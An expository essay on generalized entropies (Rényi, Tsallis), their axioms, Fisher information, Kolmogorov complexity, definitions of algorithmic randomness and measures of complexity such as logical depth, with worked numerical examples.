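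Min-entropy is useful when someone has only one chance to guess. The best single guess is right with probability 2 to the power −H_min, which is 1/2 for P and 1/8 for Q. If the passwords on a website followed P, an attacker who tried the most popular password on 1,000 accounts would get into about 500 of them. If the passwords followed Q, the attacker would get into about 125.

But P is easier to guess only for an attacker with few attempts. With four attempts per account, the attacker gets into about 523 accounts under P and 500 under Q. With five, the attacker gets into about 531 under P and 625 under Q. An attacker who keeps guessing until a password works needs 17.25 attempts on average under P and only 4.5 under Q. In 1996 Erdal Arıkan proved that this average is at most 2 to the power R_q with q = 1/2, and at least that power divided by 1 + ln N, where N is the number of outcomes. For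 P, the upper bound is 40.5 and the lower bound is about 7.8.

Other values of q have uses too. The probability that two independent draws match is Σ pᵢ², which equals 2 to the power −R₂. Tsallis entropy with q = 2 is the probability that they differ. Ecologists use it to measure diversity, since it gives the chance that two randomly chosen animals belong to different species.

| Measure | What it determines | P | Q |
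|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi entropy, q = 1/2 | Bounds on the average number of guesses | 5.34 bits | 3 bits |
| Shannon entropy | Average length of the best code, to within one digit | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Rényi entropy, q = 2 | Chance that two draws match | 1.98 bits | 3 bits |
| Min-entropy | Chance that the best single guess is right | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Tsallis entropy, q = 2 | Chance that two draws differ | 0.746 | 0.875 |

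Rényi entropy never increases as q rises, and it is constant for a uniform distribution such as Q. P therefore has higher entropy than Q for every q up to about 1.35 and lower entropy for every larger q. Which distribution is "more uncertain" depends on what the uncertainty makes difficult.

Tsallis entropy has no equally simple interpretation for most other values of q, though researchers are still looking for counterparts to Shannon's theorems. *Information-theoretic structure for the Tsallis q-entropy in statistical physics* (2026) presents a Tsallis version of the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem. In the original theorem, nearly all long messages from a well-behaved source have roughly the same probability, which Shannon entropy determines.

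### Exchanging one axiom for another

Shannon's formula follows from a short list of requirements, the Shannon–Khinchin axioms. In plain words, the version in Korbel's *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) is:

1. Small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in the entropy.
2. For a given number of outcomes, the entropy is greatest when they are all equally likely.
3. Adding an impossible outcome does not change the entropy.
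4. The entropy of two results together is the entropy of the first plus the average entropy that remains in the second once someone knows the first.

Only Shannon entropy satisfies all four requirements, apart from the choice of unit. This result is a characterization theorem, meaning a proof that only one function or family of functions meets a stated list of requirements.

The fourth axiom, the chain rule, is easy to check for P. Whether the likely outcome happened is a fifty-fifty question, so its answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If the answer is yes, no uncertainty remains, and if it is no, 64 equally likely outcomes remain, with an entropy of 6 bits. The total is 1 + (1/2)(0) + (1/2)(6) = 4 bits.

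Rényi kept the first three axioms and the sum in the fourth but changed how the average is taken. *Rényi complexity in mean-field disordered systems* (2024) compares this to calculating the resistance of parallel circuits, where the harmonic mean replaces the ordinary one. With q = 2, the Rényi average of 0 and 6 bits in the example is −log₂[(1/2)(2⁰) + (1/2)(2⁻⁶)], or about 0.98 bits instead of 3. Adding the 1 bit from the first question gives 1.98, as in the table. In general, Rényi's rule also changes the weights from pᵢ to pᵢ^q divided by the sum of all such terms, but the two branches here are equally likely, so each weight stays at 1/2. Min-entropy is the limit as q goes to infinity.

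There are two ways to get Tsallis entropy. Suyari, in *Generalization of Shannon-Khinchin Axioms to Nonextensive Systems and the Uniqueness Theorem*, keeps the ordinary sum in the fourth axiom but replaces each weight pᵢ with pᵢ^q. With q = 2, the first question has an entropy of 1/2 and the choice among 64 outcomes has an entropy of 63/64. The total is 1/2 + (1/4)(63/64), or about 0.746. This determines the formula only up to a factor that depends on q, and Tsallis's version is the simplest choice. Abe, in *Axioms and uniqueness theorem for Tsallis entropy*, changes the sum instead. If two independent results have Tsallis entropies a and b, the new rule gives the pair an entropy of

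a + b + (1 − q)ab.

With q = 2, a fair coin has a Tsallis entropy of 1/2, and two independent fair coins have 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. With Shannon or Rényi entropy, the entropy of the two coins is the sum of their individual entropies.

Tsallis and Rényi entropy both become Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. At q = 1 the sum Σ pᵢ^q equals 1, so both formulas become 0/0, and L'Hôpital's rule gives the limit as the ratio of the numerator's and denominator's derivatives with respect to q. For Tsallis entropy, the numerator's derivative is −Σ pᵢ^q ln pᵢ and the denominator's is 1, so the limit is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. For Rényi entropy in nats, the numerator, ln Σ pᵢ^q, has derivative Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ at q = 1 and the denominator's derivative is −1, so the limit is the same.

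### Fisher information and Kolmogorov complexity

Two other measures of information apply to different things. Shannon entropy describes one distribution. Fisher information, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1920s, describes a family of distributions with an adjustable parameter θ, and measures how sharply the probabilities change as θ changes:

I(θ) = Σ p(x | θ) [d ln p(x | θ)/dθ]².

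The Cramér–Rao bound uses Fisher information, I(θ), to show how precisely θ can be estimated. If a method of estimating θ from n independent observations is right on average, the variance of its estimate is at least 1/(n I(θ)). For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)). After 100 tosses, the standard deviation of such an estimate is at least 0.05 for a fair coin and at least 0.03 for a coin with θ = 0.1. A toss of the fair coin has more Shannon entropy (1 bit, compared with 0.47) but less Fisher information (4, compared with about 11). The two measures rank the coins differently because entropy measures how hard the toss is to predict, while Fisher information measures how much the toss helps in estimating θ.

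The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖r) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), connects the two measures. Apart from the unit, it is the average extra message length when an ideal code for distribution r is used for outcomes that follow p. If θ changes by a small amount δ, the divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately I(θ)δ²/2, where I(θ) is the Fisher information. Between coins with θ = 0.50 and θ = 0.51, it is about 0.0002 nats. For small changes, the Rényi and Tsallis divergences of order q are approximately q times as large, so they differ from the Kullback–Leibler divergence only by a constant factor.

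Fisher information also has a characterization theorem. Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, credit Nikolai Čencov with showing that invariance requirements single out the corresponding way of measuring distances between distributions.

Kolmogorov complexity describes a single object. For a string x, it is the length K(x) of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Switching to a different programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program can include a translator. If 1,000 fair coin tosses are recorded as zeros and ones, they are as likely to give all zeros as any other particular sequence, but a very short program prints the zeros, while a typical sequence needs a program about as long as itself. No program can calculate K(x) for every x.

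Although the definitions have little in common, their values agree on average. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that for any distribution F that a computer can calculate,

H(F) ≤ Σ F(x) K(x) ≤ H(F) + K(F) + c,

where K(F) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities and c is a constant. (This version requires programs that mark their own end.) The first inequality comes from Shannon's coding theorem, since the shortest programs are themselves a code. The other holds because someone who knows F can build a good code from its probabilities.

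Entropy and expected Kolmogorov complexity agree closely only if the distribution F is simple. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a distribution assigning probability 1 to one long patternless string. The distribution's entropy is 0, but the string's complexity is at least about its length. The theorem relating the two measures still holds, because a program that calculates this distribution must in effect contain the string.

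*Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) examines whether Rényi entropy could replace Shannon entropy in this theorem, and shows that Shannon entropy is the smallest entropy for which the relation holds. A version of P with longer strings illustrates why. It gives probability 1/2 to the string of 1,000 zeros and divides the rest evenly among all other strings of that length. The average complexity and the Shannon entropy are both roughly 500 bits, but the Rényi entropy with q = 2 is less than 2 bits. The gap grows in proportion to string length, while the distribution remains very simple to describe.

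### The dispute over Tsallis entropy

Each measure so far has had its own use, but in statistical physics, people have proposed both Shannon and Tsallis entropy for choosing a probability distribution from limited information. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that someone who knows only certain averages, such as a system's average energy, should adopt the distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy among those that fit. If the average energy is the only information, the resulting probabilities fall exponentially as energy rises, which is the standard result in physics. Maximizing Tsallis entropy can instead give a power law, under which extreme values are much more common.

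Niven (2007), in *Combinatorial Information Theory*, counted more than 1,000 refereed articles on this idea since 1988. Tsallis (2015), in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms*, lists applications including the velocities of cold atoms held by lasers and the sideways momentum of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider.

Tsallis's theoretical argument is that thermodynamics requires entropy to be extensive, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of particles N. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that people routinely confuse this property with additivity, which means that the entropies of independent systems add up. Whether an entropy is extensive depends on the kind of system. When the particles are nearly independent, the number of possible states W grows exponentially with N, so Shannon entropy, which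 is ln W for equally likely states, is extensive. With strong correlations, W may grow much more slowly. If W = N², going from 100 to 200 particles raises Shannon entropy only from 9.2 to 10.6 nats, while Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2 equals 2(N − 1) and rises from 198 to 398. Tsallis would therefore use the nonadditive formula for such systems.

Extensivity, the requirement that entropy grow in proportion to a system's size, is questionable outside thermodynamics. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, give the example of random networks, where Shannon entropy works well but is not extensive. Ten points have 45 possible links and twenty have 190, so if each link is equally likely to be present or absent, doubling the number of points more than quadruples the Shannon entropy. Somazzi and Garlaschelli would account for unusual growth by correctly describing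 which states are possible, without changing the entropy formula.

The best-known objection to Tsallis entropy uses axioms for consistent inference that John Shore and Rodney Johnson published in 1980. Roughly, these require that the answer be unique, that it not depend on how the outcomes are labeled, and that it be the same whether separate groups of outcomes, or separate systems, are treated one at a time or together. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, argue that Tsallis entropy violates the last requirement by introducing correlations that are not in the data.

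Suppose a forecaster knows only that each of two cities has a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow. Maximizing Shannon entropy gives a 49 percent chance of rain in both cities and a 9 percent chance that both stay dry, as if the two were independent. Maximizing Tsallis entropy with q = 2 gives 45 percent and 5 percent. With the Tsallis probabilities, learning that the first city stayed dry would raise the chance of rain in the second from 70 to 83 percent, although the forecaster has no data linking them.

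Tsallis replied that the axioms assume systems whose parts can be described without describing how they interact, and that nonadditive entropies are meant for systems whose parts cannot. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2015) answered in *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment* that the axioms allow interactions of any strength, as long as these enter through the data or the prior distribution. In their view, whether entropy is extensive is a result of the inference and cannot be a premise. They had also pointed out that maximizing Shannon entropy gives a power law if one fixes the average logarithm of the quantity. Tsallis objected that the probabilities in such a power law cannot add up to 1 over all positive numbers, and that a suitable constraint can produce any distribution. The first objection fails for quantities with a smallest value, such as the whole numbers from 1 up, where probabilities proportional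 to 1/k² can add up to 1. The second is fair, but it applies equally to choosing q to fit the data.

Others questioned what the axioms prove. Shore and Johnson believed that only Shannon entropy, or a function with the same maximum, satisfied them. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, build on a 1995 theorem by Jos Uffink, which says that the axioms allow any increasing function of

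(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), for any q > 0.

This family includes both Rényi and Tsallis entropy. To single out Shannon entropy, one must also assume that the joint probabilities for two systems are products of their individual probabilities whenever the data about the systems are separate. Jizba and Korbel object that having no information about a connection between the systems is different from knowing that there is none.

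They are right about the logic, but this does not justify the forecaster's 83 percent. Choosing q = 2 implies that rain in one city makes rain in the other less likely, and someone who doesn't know whether the weather in the two cities is linked has no reason to expect that. Jizba and Korbel have a better example from quantum physics, where maximizing Shannon entropy can itself add a connection. For certain measurements on a pair of particles, when the measured average is between about 0.41 and 0.5, it predicts that the particles are entangled even though a state without entanglement fits the data equally well. Using q of 2 or more avoids this false prediction.

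### What the data can and cannot distinguish

Part of the dispute disappears once q is fixed, because Rényi entropy is then an increasing function of Tsallis entropy. In nats,

R_q = ln[1 + (1 − q) S_q] / (1 − q).

The distribution that maximizes Tsallis entropy under given constraints therefore also maximizes Rényi entropy under them. The forecaster gets 45 percent and 5 percent with either measure. A good fit to data supports the distribution but cannot show that Tsallis entropy is the right measure. Korbel adds that such distributions can come from maximizing Shannon entropy under a different constraint, or from ordinary physics when a system exchanges heat with surroundings of limited size.

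The two entropies still differ in the values they assign. For eight equally likely outcomes, Rényi entropy is 3 bits for every q, while Tsallis entropy is 0.875 for q = 2 and about 3.66 for q = 1/2. Somazzi and Garlaschelli propose as an axiom that the entropy of a uniform distribution should not depend on q, since such a distribution contains no information about q. Rényi's is the only entropy in Uffink's family that satisfies this axiom. The choice also affects thermodynamics, because physicists define temperature by how entropy changes with energy. *Revisiting entropies* (2025) concludes that Tsallis entropy is a formally consistent generalization but violates the zeroth law of thermodynamics, under which two bodies each in thermal equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other.

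The dispute was still open in 2026. In a June review, Korbel sided with Uffink, arguing that nobody should assume independence when the data only describe each system separately. The same month, Trésor and colleagues reached the opposite result. They start from the principle that an inference should not change when someone restates the same problem, for instance by counting the people in a building by floor instead of by room. This principle leaves a broad family of divergences, which two further independence requirements narrow to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That divergence amounts to Shannon entropy when the starting distribution is uniform. Meanwhile, physicists still treat q as something to measure. *Bounds on the Tsallis Parameter from a deformed Neutrino Sector* (2026) looks for limits on its value in the early universe.

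### How much a characterization theorem proves

Under a characterization theorem, anyone who accepts certain axioms must accept a certain formula. Lad, Sanfilippo and Agrò (2015) recount in *Extropy* that Shannon considered his own characterization theorem unnecessary for the theory of communication and thought it mainly made his definitions more plausible. He saw their real justification in what people could do with them.

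Jaynes wanted more from the theorem but was not satisfied with it. He wrote that the chain rule "does not seem quite so intuitively compelling" as the other axioms, and set readers an exercise: find a different rule that works, or explain why there is none. Lad and colleagues offer a solution. They keep Shannon's other two axioms, which were continuity and growth with the number of equally likely outcomes, and replace the chain rule with one that leads to a measure they call extropy:

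J = −Σ (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ).

With two outcomes, extropy equals Shannon entropy. With three or more, it can rank distributions differently than entropy does, as it does for P (about 0.84 nats) and Q (about 0.93 nats). Extropy never exceeds 1 nat, however many outcomes there are. Lad and colleagues use it to help score probability forecasts.

Extropy only partly answers Jaynes's exercise, because the new rule is the extropy formula rearranged, and it is hard to see why anyone would have proposed it without already having the formula. The axioms for Tsallis entropy have a similar weakness, since both Suyari and Abe write q directly into the fourth axiom. Their proofs show that Tsallis entropy is a coherent alternative, but not that any physical system requires it. The chain rule, by contrast, can be motivated without mentioning logarithms. If someone describes an outcome in two steps, the average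 length of the whole description is the average length of the first part plus the ordinary average length of the second.

Researchers have read the Shore–Johnson axioms differently and drawn opposite conclusions about Tsallis entropy. Before Pressé and colleagues used the axioms against it, *Constraints and relative entropies in nonextensive statistical mechanics* cited them in favor of a version of Tsallis's theory that uses specially weighted averages. *Generalized molecular chaos hypothesis and H-theorem* (2009) argued for ordinary averages instead and doubted that the axioms applied. *Is Sharma-Mittal entropy really a step beyond Tsallis and Renyi entropies?* found that Tsallis's relative entropy conforms to the axioms but Rényi's does not. *Overcoming the Artificial Biases for the Nonadditive q-Entropy* (2018) accepted Pressé and colleagues' objection and proposed a repair.

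Niven concludes that axiomatic arguments are too easy to vary, and would derive entropy by counting the arrangements that a system allows. Korbel similarly recommends choosing an entropy based on how a system's states are counted or how it changes over time. This is good advice for physics, but the axioms are still useful. They show that the Shannon, Rényi and Tsallis entropies differ in one rule for combining uncertainties, the chain rule, and people can often check whether that rule suits their purpose. It holds for an engineer who wants to minimize the average number of digits sent, because that calls for ordinary averages, but not for someone who wants to measure how likely an attacker's first guess is to be right.

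The most useful evidence for Tsallis entropy would be a value of q derived from the physics before anyone looks at the data. Tsallis concedes that q is often just fitted, and compares this to astronomers fitting planetary orbits because they cannot know every mass exactly. But he also cites cases in which theory gives the value. For cold atoms in a lattice of laser light, q = 1 + 44E/U, where U is the depth of the lattice and E is the energy an atom gains by recoiling from a single photon. If U is 88 times E, q should be 1.5, and an experimenter can change the depth and check whether the velocities change as predicted. Success would confirm the distribution, although a defender of Rényi entropy could claim the same result as support.

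## Random sequences: definitions that agree and definitions that do not

If a coin landed heads 100 times in a row, nearly everyone would suspect that the coin was unfair, although a fair coin is as likely to produce that sequence as any other of the same length. Probability theory cannot explain this suspicion, so mathematicians have tried to define what makes an individual sequence random. Several very different definitions proved equivalent, but small changes to them produced rival definitions, some of which also have equivalent formulations.

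### Von Mises's collectives and Ville's objection

Richard von Mises, who wanted to base probability on random sequences, proposed a definition of them in 1919. He called an infinite sequence of zeros and ones a collective if it satisfied two axioms, which Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen state in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*. First, the proportion of ones must approach a limit. Second, it must approach the same limit in every infinite subsequence chosen by a selection rule, which decides whether to include a term by looking only at earlier terms. The sequence 010101… satisfies the first axiom but not the second, because the rule "take every second term" selects only ones. Von Mises saw the second axiom as a ban on gambling systems, because under it nobody can improve the odds by choosing when to bet.

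Von Mises did not specify exactly which selection rules to allow. If all rules are allowed, no interesting collectives exist, because for any sequence some rule happens to select exactly the 1s. In the 1930s Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist for any countable list of rules, and in 1940 Alonzo Church proposed allowing the rules that a computer could follow.

Wald's construction also shows that a sequence can satisfy the definition even if its ones never outnumber its zeros at any point. If the only rule is "select every term that follows a 1", the construction alternates 0 and 1 in the places that the rule selects, and separately in the places that it skips. The result is 01 0011 0011 0011…, and half of the selected terms are ones, as the second axiom requires. But each alternating series starts with 0, so the ones never outnumber the zeros. A longer list of rules makes the sequence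 less regular, but this remains true. In 1939 Jean Ville published a proof that such a sequence exists for every countable list of rules. In tosses of a fair coin, ones and zeros would each take the lead infinitely often with probability 1.

A gambler can get rich by betting on these sequences. In the example, the next term must be 0 whenever there have been equally many zeros and ones, so someone who bets everything on 0 at those moments multiplies their money by 1,024 within the first 35 terms. Adding the rule "select when the numbers are equal" would exclude this sequence, but by Ville's theorem there is another that satisfies the longer list. If the list also includes a rule for each possible size of the zeros' lead, the lead must grow without limit, though too slowly to affect the limiting proportion. A gambler who bets one dollar on 0 every time then has winnings that grow without limit.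 Selection rules cannot rule this out, because they concern only the proportion of ones.

Ville proposed using betting strategies instead of selection rules. Let m(x) be a gambler's capital after the results x. The gambler may never go into debt, and fair odds require that

m(x) = [m(x0) + m(x1)] / 2,

where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 or a 1. Ville called such a function a martingale. With a fair coin, the probability that a gambler ever multiplies the starting capital by C is at most 1/C, so unlimited winnings have probability 0. (The same inequality limits how often a Bayesian's odds against a fair coin can reach 20 to 1.) Conversely, for any set of sequences with probability 0, some strategy wins without limit on all of them.

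Wald protested that critics who had faulted collectives for excluding some sequences now faulted them for excluding too few. Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change the definition. His position was consistent, because he needed random sequences only to define probabilities as stable frequencies. Ville wanted a random sequence to have the other properties that hold with probability 1 in probability theory. Khrennikov (2015), in *Randomness*, calls Ville's principle completely foreign to von Mises, whose collectives give probabilities to single results and not to sets of whole sequences. Bienvenu and Shen (2018), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, also allow that von Mises's axioms may have been meant to capture only some properties of random sequences.

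However, Ville's principle can't apply to every property. A fair coin's results differ from any given infinite sequence with probability 1, but that sequence doesn't differ from itself, so no sequence would count as random.

### Three routes to Martin-Löf randomness

In 1966 Per Martin-Löf avoided this problem by counting only the properties that an algorithm can test. Franklin and Porter (2019), in *Key Developments in Algorithmic Randomness*, present his definition as an idealized version of statistical testing. A Martin-Löf test is a series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃, … such that a fair coin produces a sequence in Uᵢ with probability at most 2⁻ⁱ. A single program must list, for each i, the finite beginnings that place a sequence in Uᵢ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uᵢ. It is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test.

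An alternative is to define a random sequence as one that no program can compress. Let K be Kolmogorov complexity, for programs that mark their own end. A sequence is incompressible in this sense if there is a constant c such that, for every n,

K(first n digits) ≥ n − c.

Whether randomness can be defined as incompressibility depends on the kind of program allowed. Martin-Löf tried programs that need not mark their end, and found that every sequence then has infinitely many beginnings that can be compressed by about log₂ n digits, where n is the length of the beginning. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently found a version of the definition that works, and proved it equivalent to passing every Martin-Löf test.

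Schnorr also proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if no betting strategy whose capital a program can approximate from below wins without limit on it. Such a program produces rising estimates that approach the strategy's capital, but it need not indicate how close they are.

A sequence that repeats each digit once, such as 1100111100…, fails all three definitions. The first i pairs of fair coin flips all match with probability 2⁻ⁱ, so a test can let Uᵢ contain the sequences whose first i pairs match. A program of only about n/2 digits can reproduce the first n digits. A gambler who bets everything that the second digit of each pair will match the first multiplies their capital by 1,024 after ten pairs.

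The general proofs also convert one kind of evidence against randomness into another. Given a betting strategy that starts with 1 unit, let Uᵢ contain the sequences on which its capital exceeds 2ⁱ. By Ville's inequality, Uᵢ has probability at most 2⁻ⁱ. Beyond this bound, the test requires only that a program eventually detect when the capital passes 2ⁱ, which it can do if it can approximate the capital from below.

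This agreement led some authors to propose that Martin-Löf randomness captures the intuitive concept of randomness. Porter (2012), in *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness*, calls this the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis. It is modeled on the Church–Turing thesis, and Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, agrees that some of the evidence for the two is comparable, since different reasonable attempts to formalize randomness lead to the same class of sequences. These sequences also obey the standard laws of probability, including the one that Ville's sequences violate.

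The analogy is much weaker when the details change. The same functions count as computable after such changes to Turing's definition, but Franklin and Porter report that changing a technical detail of Martin-Löf's often produces a different class of sequences.

### Schnorr's weaker definitions

In *A Unified Approach to the Definition of Random Sequences* (1971), Schnorr argued that Martin-Löf's definition was too strong. He saw no reason why a program should be able to approximate a gambler's capital from below but not from above, and he proved that reversing this requirement gives a different definition. Computable randomness instead requires that a program can calculate the capital to any desired accuracy. A sequence is computably random if no such betting strategy can increase the gambler's capital without limit on it.

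Schnorr also objected that a gambler might win too slowly for anyone to notice. The gambler's capital could pass 10, 100 and 1,000 after waits so long that no computable function bounds them. A sequence is Schnorr random if no computable strategy wins on it at a computable rate. This means that for every computable strategy and every computable function g that grows without limit, the gambler's capital after n terms exceeds g(n) for only finitely many n.

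The weaker definitions allow fewer strategies for refuting a claim of randomness, so more sequences count as random under them. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse holds.

Schnorr preferred the last definition mainly because he thought random sequences should have only those properties with a "physical meaning", by which he meant properties that statistical experience could establish. A sequence that no effective process can show to be non-random behaves like a random sequence, and he thought the definition should count it as one. He also argued that different approaches converge on this definition. Schnorr randomness is equivalent to avoiding every set of probability 0 in the sense of the constructivist L. E. J. Brouwer, and it can be formulated in terms of program length. A third equivalence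 surprised him most, because it revives von Mises's idea. A sequence is Schnorr random if and only if it still satisfies the law of large numbers after any constructive transformation that preserves probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* objects that having a property is not the same as there being good evidence for it. Schnorr could reply that his definition is meant for statistics, where evidence matters most. Other results are harder to answer. In a Martin-Löf random sequence, the odd terms don't help to predict the even terms, or vice versa, but there is a Schnorr random sequence in which a program can compute either half from the other. Some Schnorr random sequences even violate von Mises's second axiom for computable selection rules, because a rule may select terms so rarely that a gambler who uses it wins too slowly to violate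 Schnorr's condition.

Martin-Löf's definition can also seem too weak. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses eventually stops. Its binary digits are Martin-Löf random, yet a program can produce rising estimates that approach Ω, and anyone who knew all the digits could work out whether any given program stops. A stronger definition, 2-randomness, excludes Ω by allowing tests that use a complete list of which programs stop.

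With probability 1, a fair coin produces a sequence that is random under all of these definitions, so the differences between them don't matter for coin tossing. André Nies, Frank Stephan and Sebastiaan Terwijn showed exactly where the Martin-Löf, computable and Schnorr definitions can disagree: only on sequences that would let a program compute a function that eventually outgrows every computable function. The choice between them matters mainly in theorems about exactly which sequences behave well.

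### Porter's test

In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness*, Porter (2016) rejects the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis and its rivals, and argues against judging a definition of randomness by whether it captures the intuitive concept. In an earlier dissertation, Porter had challenged defenders of such theses to describe the intuitive concept precisely enough to rule out the alternatives. Turing did this for computability by analyzing what a clerk can do in one step. It is hard to see how to do the same for randomness. Most people would agree that a random sequence should be unpredictable, but they have no intuitions about whether a gambler's capital must be computable or only approximable from below.

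Porter would instead ask whether a definition captures a notion of "almost everywhere typicality". Many theorems establish that something is true almost everywhere, meaning at every point outside a set of total length zero, without identifying the points. A number between 0 and 1 counts as random if its binary digits form a random sequence, so a definition of randomness can identify those points.

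One such theorem, due to Henri Lebesgue, is that every function of bounded variation, meaning one whose total rise and fall is finite, is differentiable almost everywhere. That is, it has a definite slope at almost every point. For example, |x − 1/3| has a sharp corner at 1/3 but a definite slope everywhere else. The binary expansion of 1/3 is 0.010101…, which is not random under any of the definitions.

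In 1975 the Czech mathematician Osvald Demuth obtained a more exact result, which *Lowness, randomness, and computable analysis* (2016) states in modern terms: a number z is Martin-Löf random if and only if every computable function of bounded variation is differentiable at z. *Randomness and Differentiability* (Brattka, Miller and Nies, 2011) gave new proofs and constructed a single computable function that is differentiable only at Martin-Löf random points.

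They also showed that other definitions of randomness correspond to other classes of functions. A number z is computably random if and only if every computable function that never decreases is differentiable at z. For Schnorr randomness, the computable functions must be absolutely continuous, meaning that integrating their slopes recovers them, and must have computable variation.

The average slope of a function over an interval is the mean of its average slopes over the two halves, which is the condition for a martingale. A function that never decreases therefore defines a strategy for betting on binary digits, and the strategy is computable if the function is. The gambler's capital is the function's average slope over the current interval, which each new digit halves. For √x, the average slope from 0 to 2⁻ⁿ is 2 to the power n/2, so the gambler starts with 1 unit and has 1,024 after twenty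 zeros in a row.

Every function of bounded variation is the difference of two nondecreasing functions, so in ordinary analysis a theorem about one kind of function extends easily to the other. But a computable function of bounded variation may not be the difference of two *computable* nondecreasing functions. This is why the theorem about functions of bounded variation requires a stronger definition of randomness than the theorem about nondecreasing functions.

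*S2a-reducibility and differentiation in Martin-Löf random reals* (2026) cites a result by Titov about functions of finite variation. If such a function is computable at every point below a Martin-Löf random number, it has a slope from the left at that number, even if it is not computable there.

These theorems weaken the argument from convergence for Martin-Löf randomness. Its equivalent forms show that it is a natural class, but Schnorr randomness has equivalent forms too, and each of the three definitions describes exactly where some theorem of analysis holds. Independent work on computability in the 1930s led to a single class of functions, but Demuth independently discovered both Martin-Löf randomness and computable randomness, so independent discovery does not settle which definition of randomness is correct. Franklin concludes that consensus on a thesis for randomness is unlikely.

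The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not reject the thesis as readily. It says that few people would intuitively connect randomness with slopes, and that the direct arguments against Schnorr randomness may still give some support to Martin-Löf's definition. This is reasonable if the aim is to capture the intuitive concept, but Porter denies that it should be.

### Which variants deserve attention

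Porter's test may accept too many definitions. A sequence is Kurtz random if it belongs to every set of probability 1 whose members a program can recognize from a finite beginning. In 2013 Kenshi Miyabe characterized this definition, too, by a theorem about differentiation. Yet in some Kurtz random sequences the proportion of ones never approaches a limit, and Franklin and Porter grant that one can reasonably deny that Kurtz randomness is a proper notion of randomness. The intuitive concept is therefore still enough to rule out some definitions, even if it is not enough to choose among the rest.

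Franklin and Porter also address the worry that researchers are simply inventing definitions and exploring their features, replying that not every variant has proved significant. Researchers typically pay attention to a definition if it has several equivalent formulations, interacts well with concepts from computability theory, or gives insight into something broader, such as where almost-everywhere theorems hold. This is a sensible guide to what is worth studying, but a definition can meet it without deserving the name "random". Kurtz randomness, for example, is fruitful in Carnap's terms but not similar enough to the concept it would replace.

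## Complexity: a long list of measures, some of them equivalent

In 2001 the physicist Seth Lloyd published what he called a nonexhaustive list of measures of complexity. According to Wiesner and Ladyman's *Measuring complexity* (2019), the list has over forty entries, and scientists have defined many more measures since. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249*, Lloyd recalls that in the 1980s his supervisor, Heinz Pagels, wanted a single measure that a handheld device could display as a number. Lloyd spent a month in a library looking for candidates and found that nearly every field already had its own.

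Lloyd's list groups the measures by three questions: how hard something is to describe, how hard it is to create, and how organized it is. Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a string) measure difficulty of description, and the number of steps in a computation measures difficulty of creation. Lloyd argued that having so many measures didn't show confusion in the field, because most were variations on a few themes. He compared the situation to electromagnetism before Maxwell's equations, when physicists thought electric and magnetic forces were different things because they had met them in different experiments.

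The comparison with Maxwell suggests that future mathematics may yet unify the measures, and this has partly happened. Gell-Mann and Lloyd expected less unification. They wrote in 2003 that capturing every notion of complexity would take "a great many different concepts", although they thought that one of their own, effective complexity, came closest to what people usually mean. On The Jim Rutt Show, Lloyd takes a pluralist view and advises using whichever measure works.

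### Why description length is not enough

One string of about a million bits is all ones. A second records a million tosses of a fair coin. A third is a table covering all 1,048,575 programs shorter than 20 bits, with a 1 for each program that eventually stops and a 0 for each that runs forever.

Under Kolmogorov complexity, a string of ones is very simple, and a string of coin tosses, which is pure noise, is as complex as a string can be. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) object in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* that random strings have almost none of the structure people have in mind when they call something complex.

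The table has the opposite problem. Someone who knows how many of the programs stop can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. That number takes only about 20 bits to write down, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead, nearly as low as that of the string of ones. Yet *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) uses such a table as its example of very complicated structure.

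### Measuring history

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring time instead of length. The logical depth of a string x is

depth_c(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is at most K(x) + c bits long,

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small allowance. The allowance matters because a program slightly longer than the shortest one may be much faster. The ones are shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. The coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest program simply contains them and copies them out. The table is deep, because a short program has to wait for the slowest of the programs that stop. A program containing the whole table would be fast, but it would be about a million bits too long to count.

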